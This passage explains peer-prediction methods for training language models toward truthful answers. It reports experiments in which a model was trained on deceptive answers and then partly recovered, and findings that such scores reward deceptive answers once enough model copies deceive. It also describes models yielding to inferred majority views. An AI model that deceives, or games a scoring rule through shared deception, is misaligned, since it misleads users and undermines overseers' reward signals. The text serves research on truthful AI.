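The serum belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score answers by comparing them with other respondents' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a version in which a separate model, the expert, tries to predict one participant's answer before and after reading another's. If A_s is the answer being scored and A_t is the answer to predict, then

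score = log P(A_t given A_s) − log P(A_t)

For example, if reading one answer raises the probability the expert gives to another participant's answer from 20% to 50%, the first answer earns a score of log(0.50/0.20) = 0.92. The idea is that honest, informative answers give the expert more information about the world, which helps it predict what others will say. Under certain assumptions, including that all participants have the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by being the only one to deceive.

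Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer-prediction scores over those with low scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. The same training barely changed an ordinary Llama model. Training on peer-prediction scores therefore seems better at recovering answers that a model has learned to hide than at adding new knowledge.

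The scores can also favour deception if enough participants deceive. In groups of four copies of Llama, with a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two or more copies were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers usually still scored higher, though the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. A shared misconception might have a similar effect, because one wrong answer can help predict another.

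How well the scores matched accuracy also depended on the subject. Across areas of mathematics, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.80, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. If the method works on popular misconceptions as it does on general knowledge, it may be least reliable on the questions where following the majority does the most harm.

The table compares what each method rewards with the kind of influence the researchers tested.

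| Method | What training favours | Other views in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, synthetic data, pinpoint tuning, SMART | The correct answer under pressure | A user's stated opinion |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | Answers more common than predicted, and accurate predictions | A user's stated opinion; the model also predicted people's answers during training |
| Peer Truth Serum | Matching a peer on an answer that has been rare | A user's stated opinion |
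| Qiu and colleagues' peer prediction | Answers that help predict other answers | Actual answers from other models or copies, used only for scoring |

None of these experiments tested whether the trained model resists a majority opinion that it has predicted but not been told. A model that resists a user may still yield to such a majority, since Fu and colleagues found that models that yielded less to stated opinions tended to yield more to opinions they inferred.

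### Why agreement can't replace checking

Rewards based on other answers work only if those answers contain information about the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that voting and related methods did not consistently improve accuracy over a single answer, even with 25 times the computation. Voting sometimes helped. On factual questions, for example, a majority vote raised the accuracy of the 20-billion-parameter model in their study from 74% with a single answer to 80%. But on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, no model's majority was right more than 29% of the time, so rewarding the majority answer would usually have reinforced a wrong one.

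Using different models doesn't fully solve this, because they share many of their errors. To test whether shared knowledge was the only cause, the researchers showed models random strings of 32 characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, scoring as high as 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models may agree partly because they tend to choose between options in similar ways.

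The models in this study were much better at predicting how other models would vote than at judging whether their own answers were correct. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using these predictions to decide when to check an answer, not to choose the answer. A system could use them to flag questions on which models are likely to share a mistake, then look up a source, use a tool or pass the question to a person. The researchers did not test such a system.
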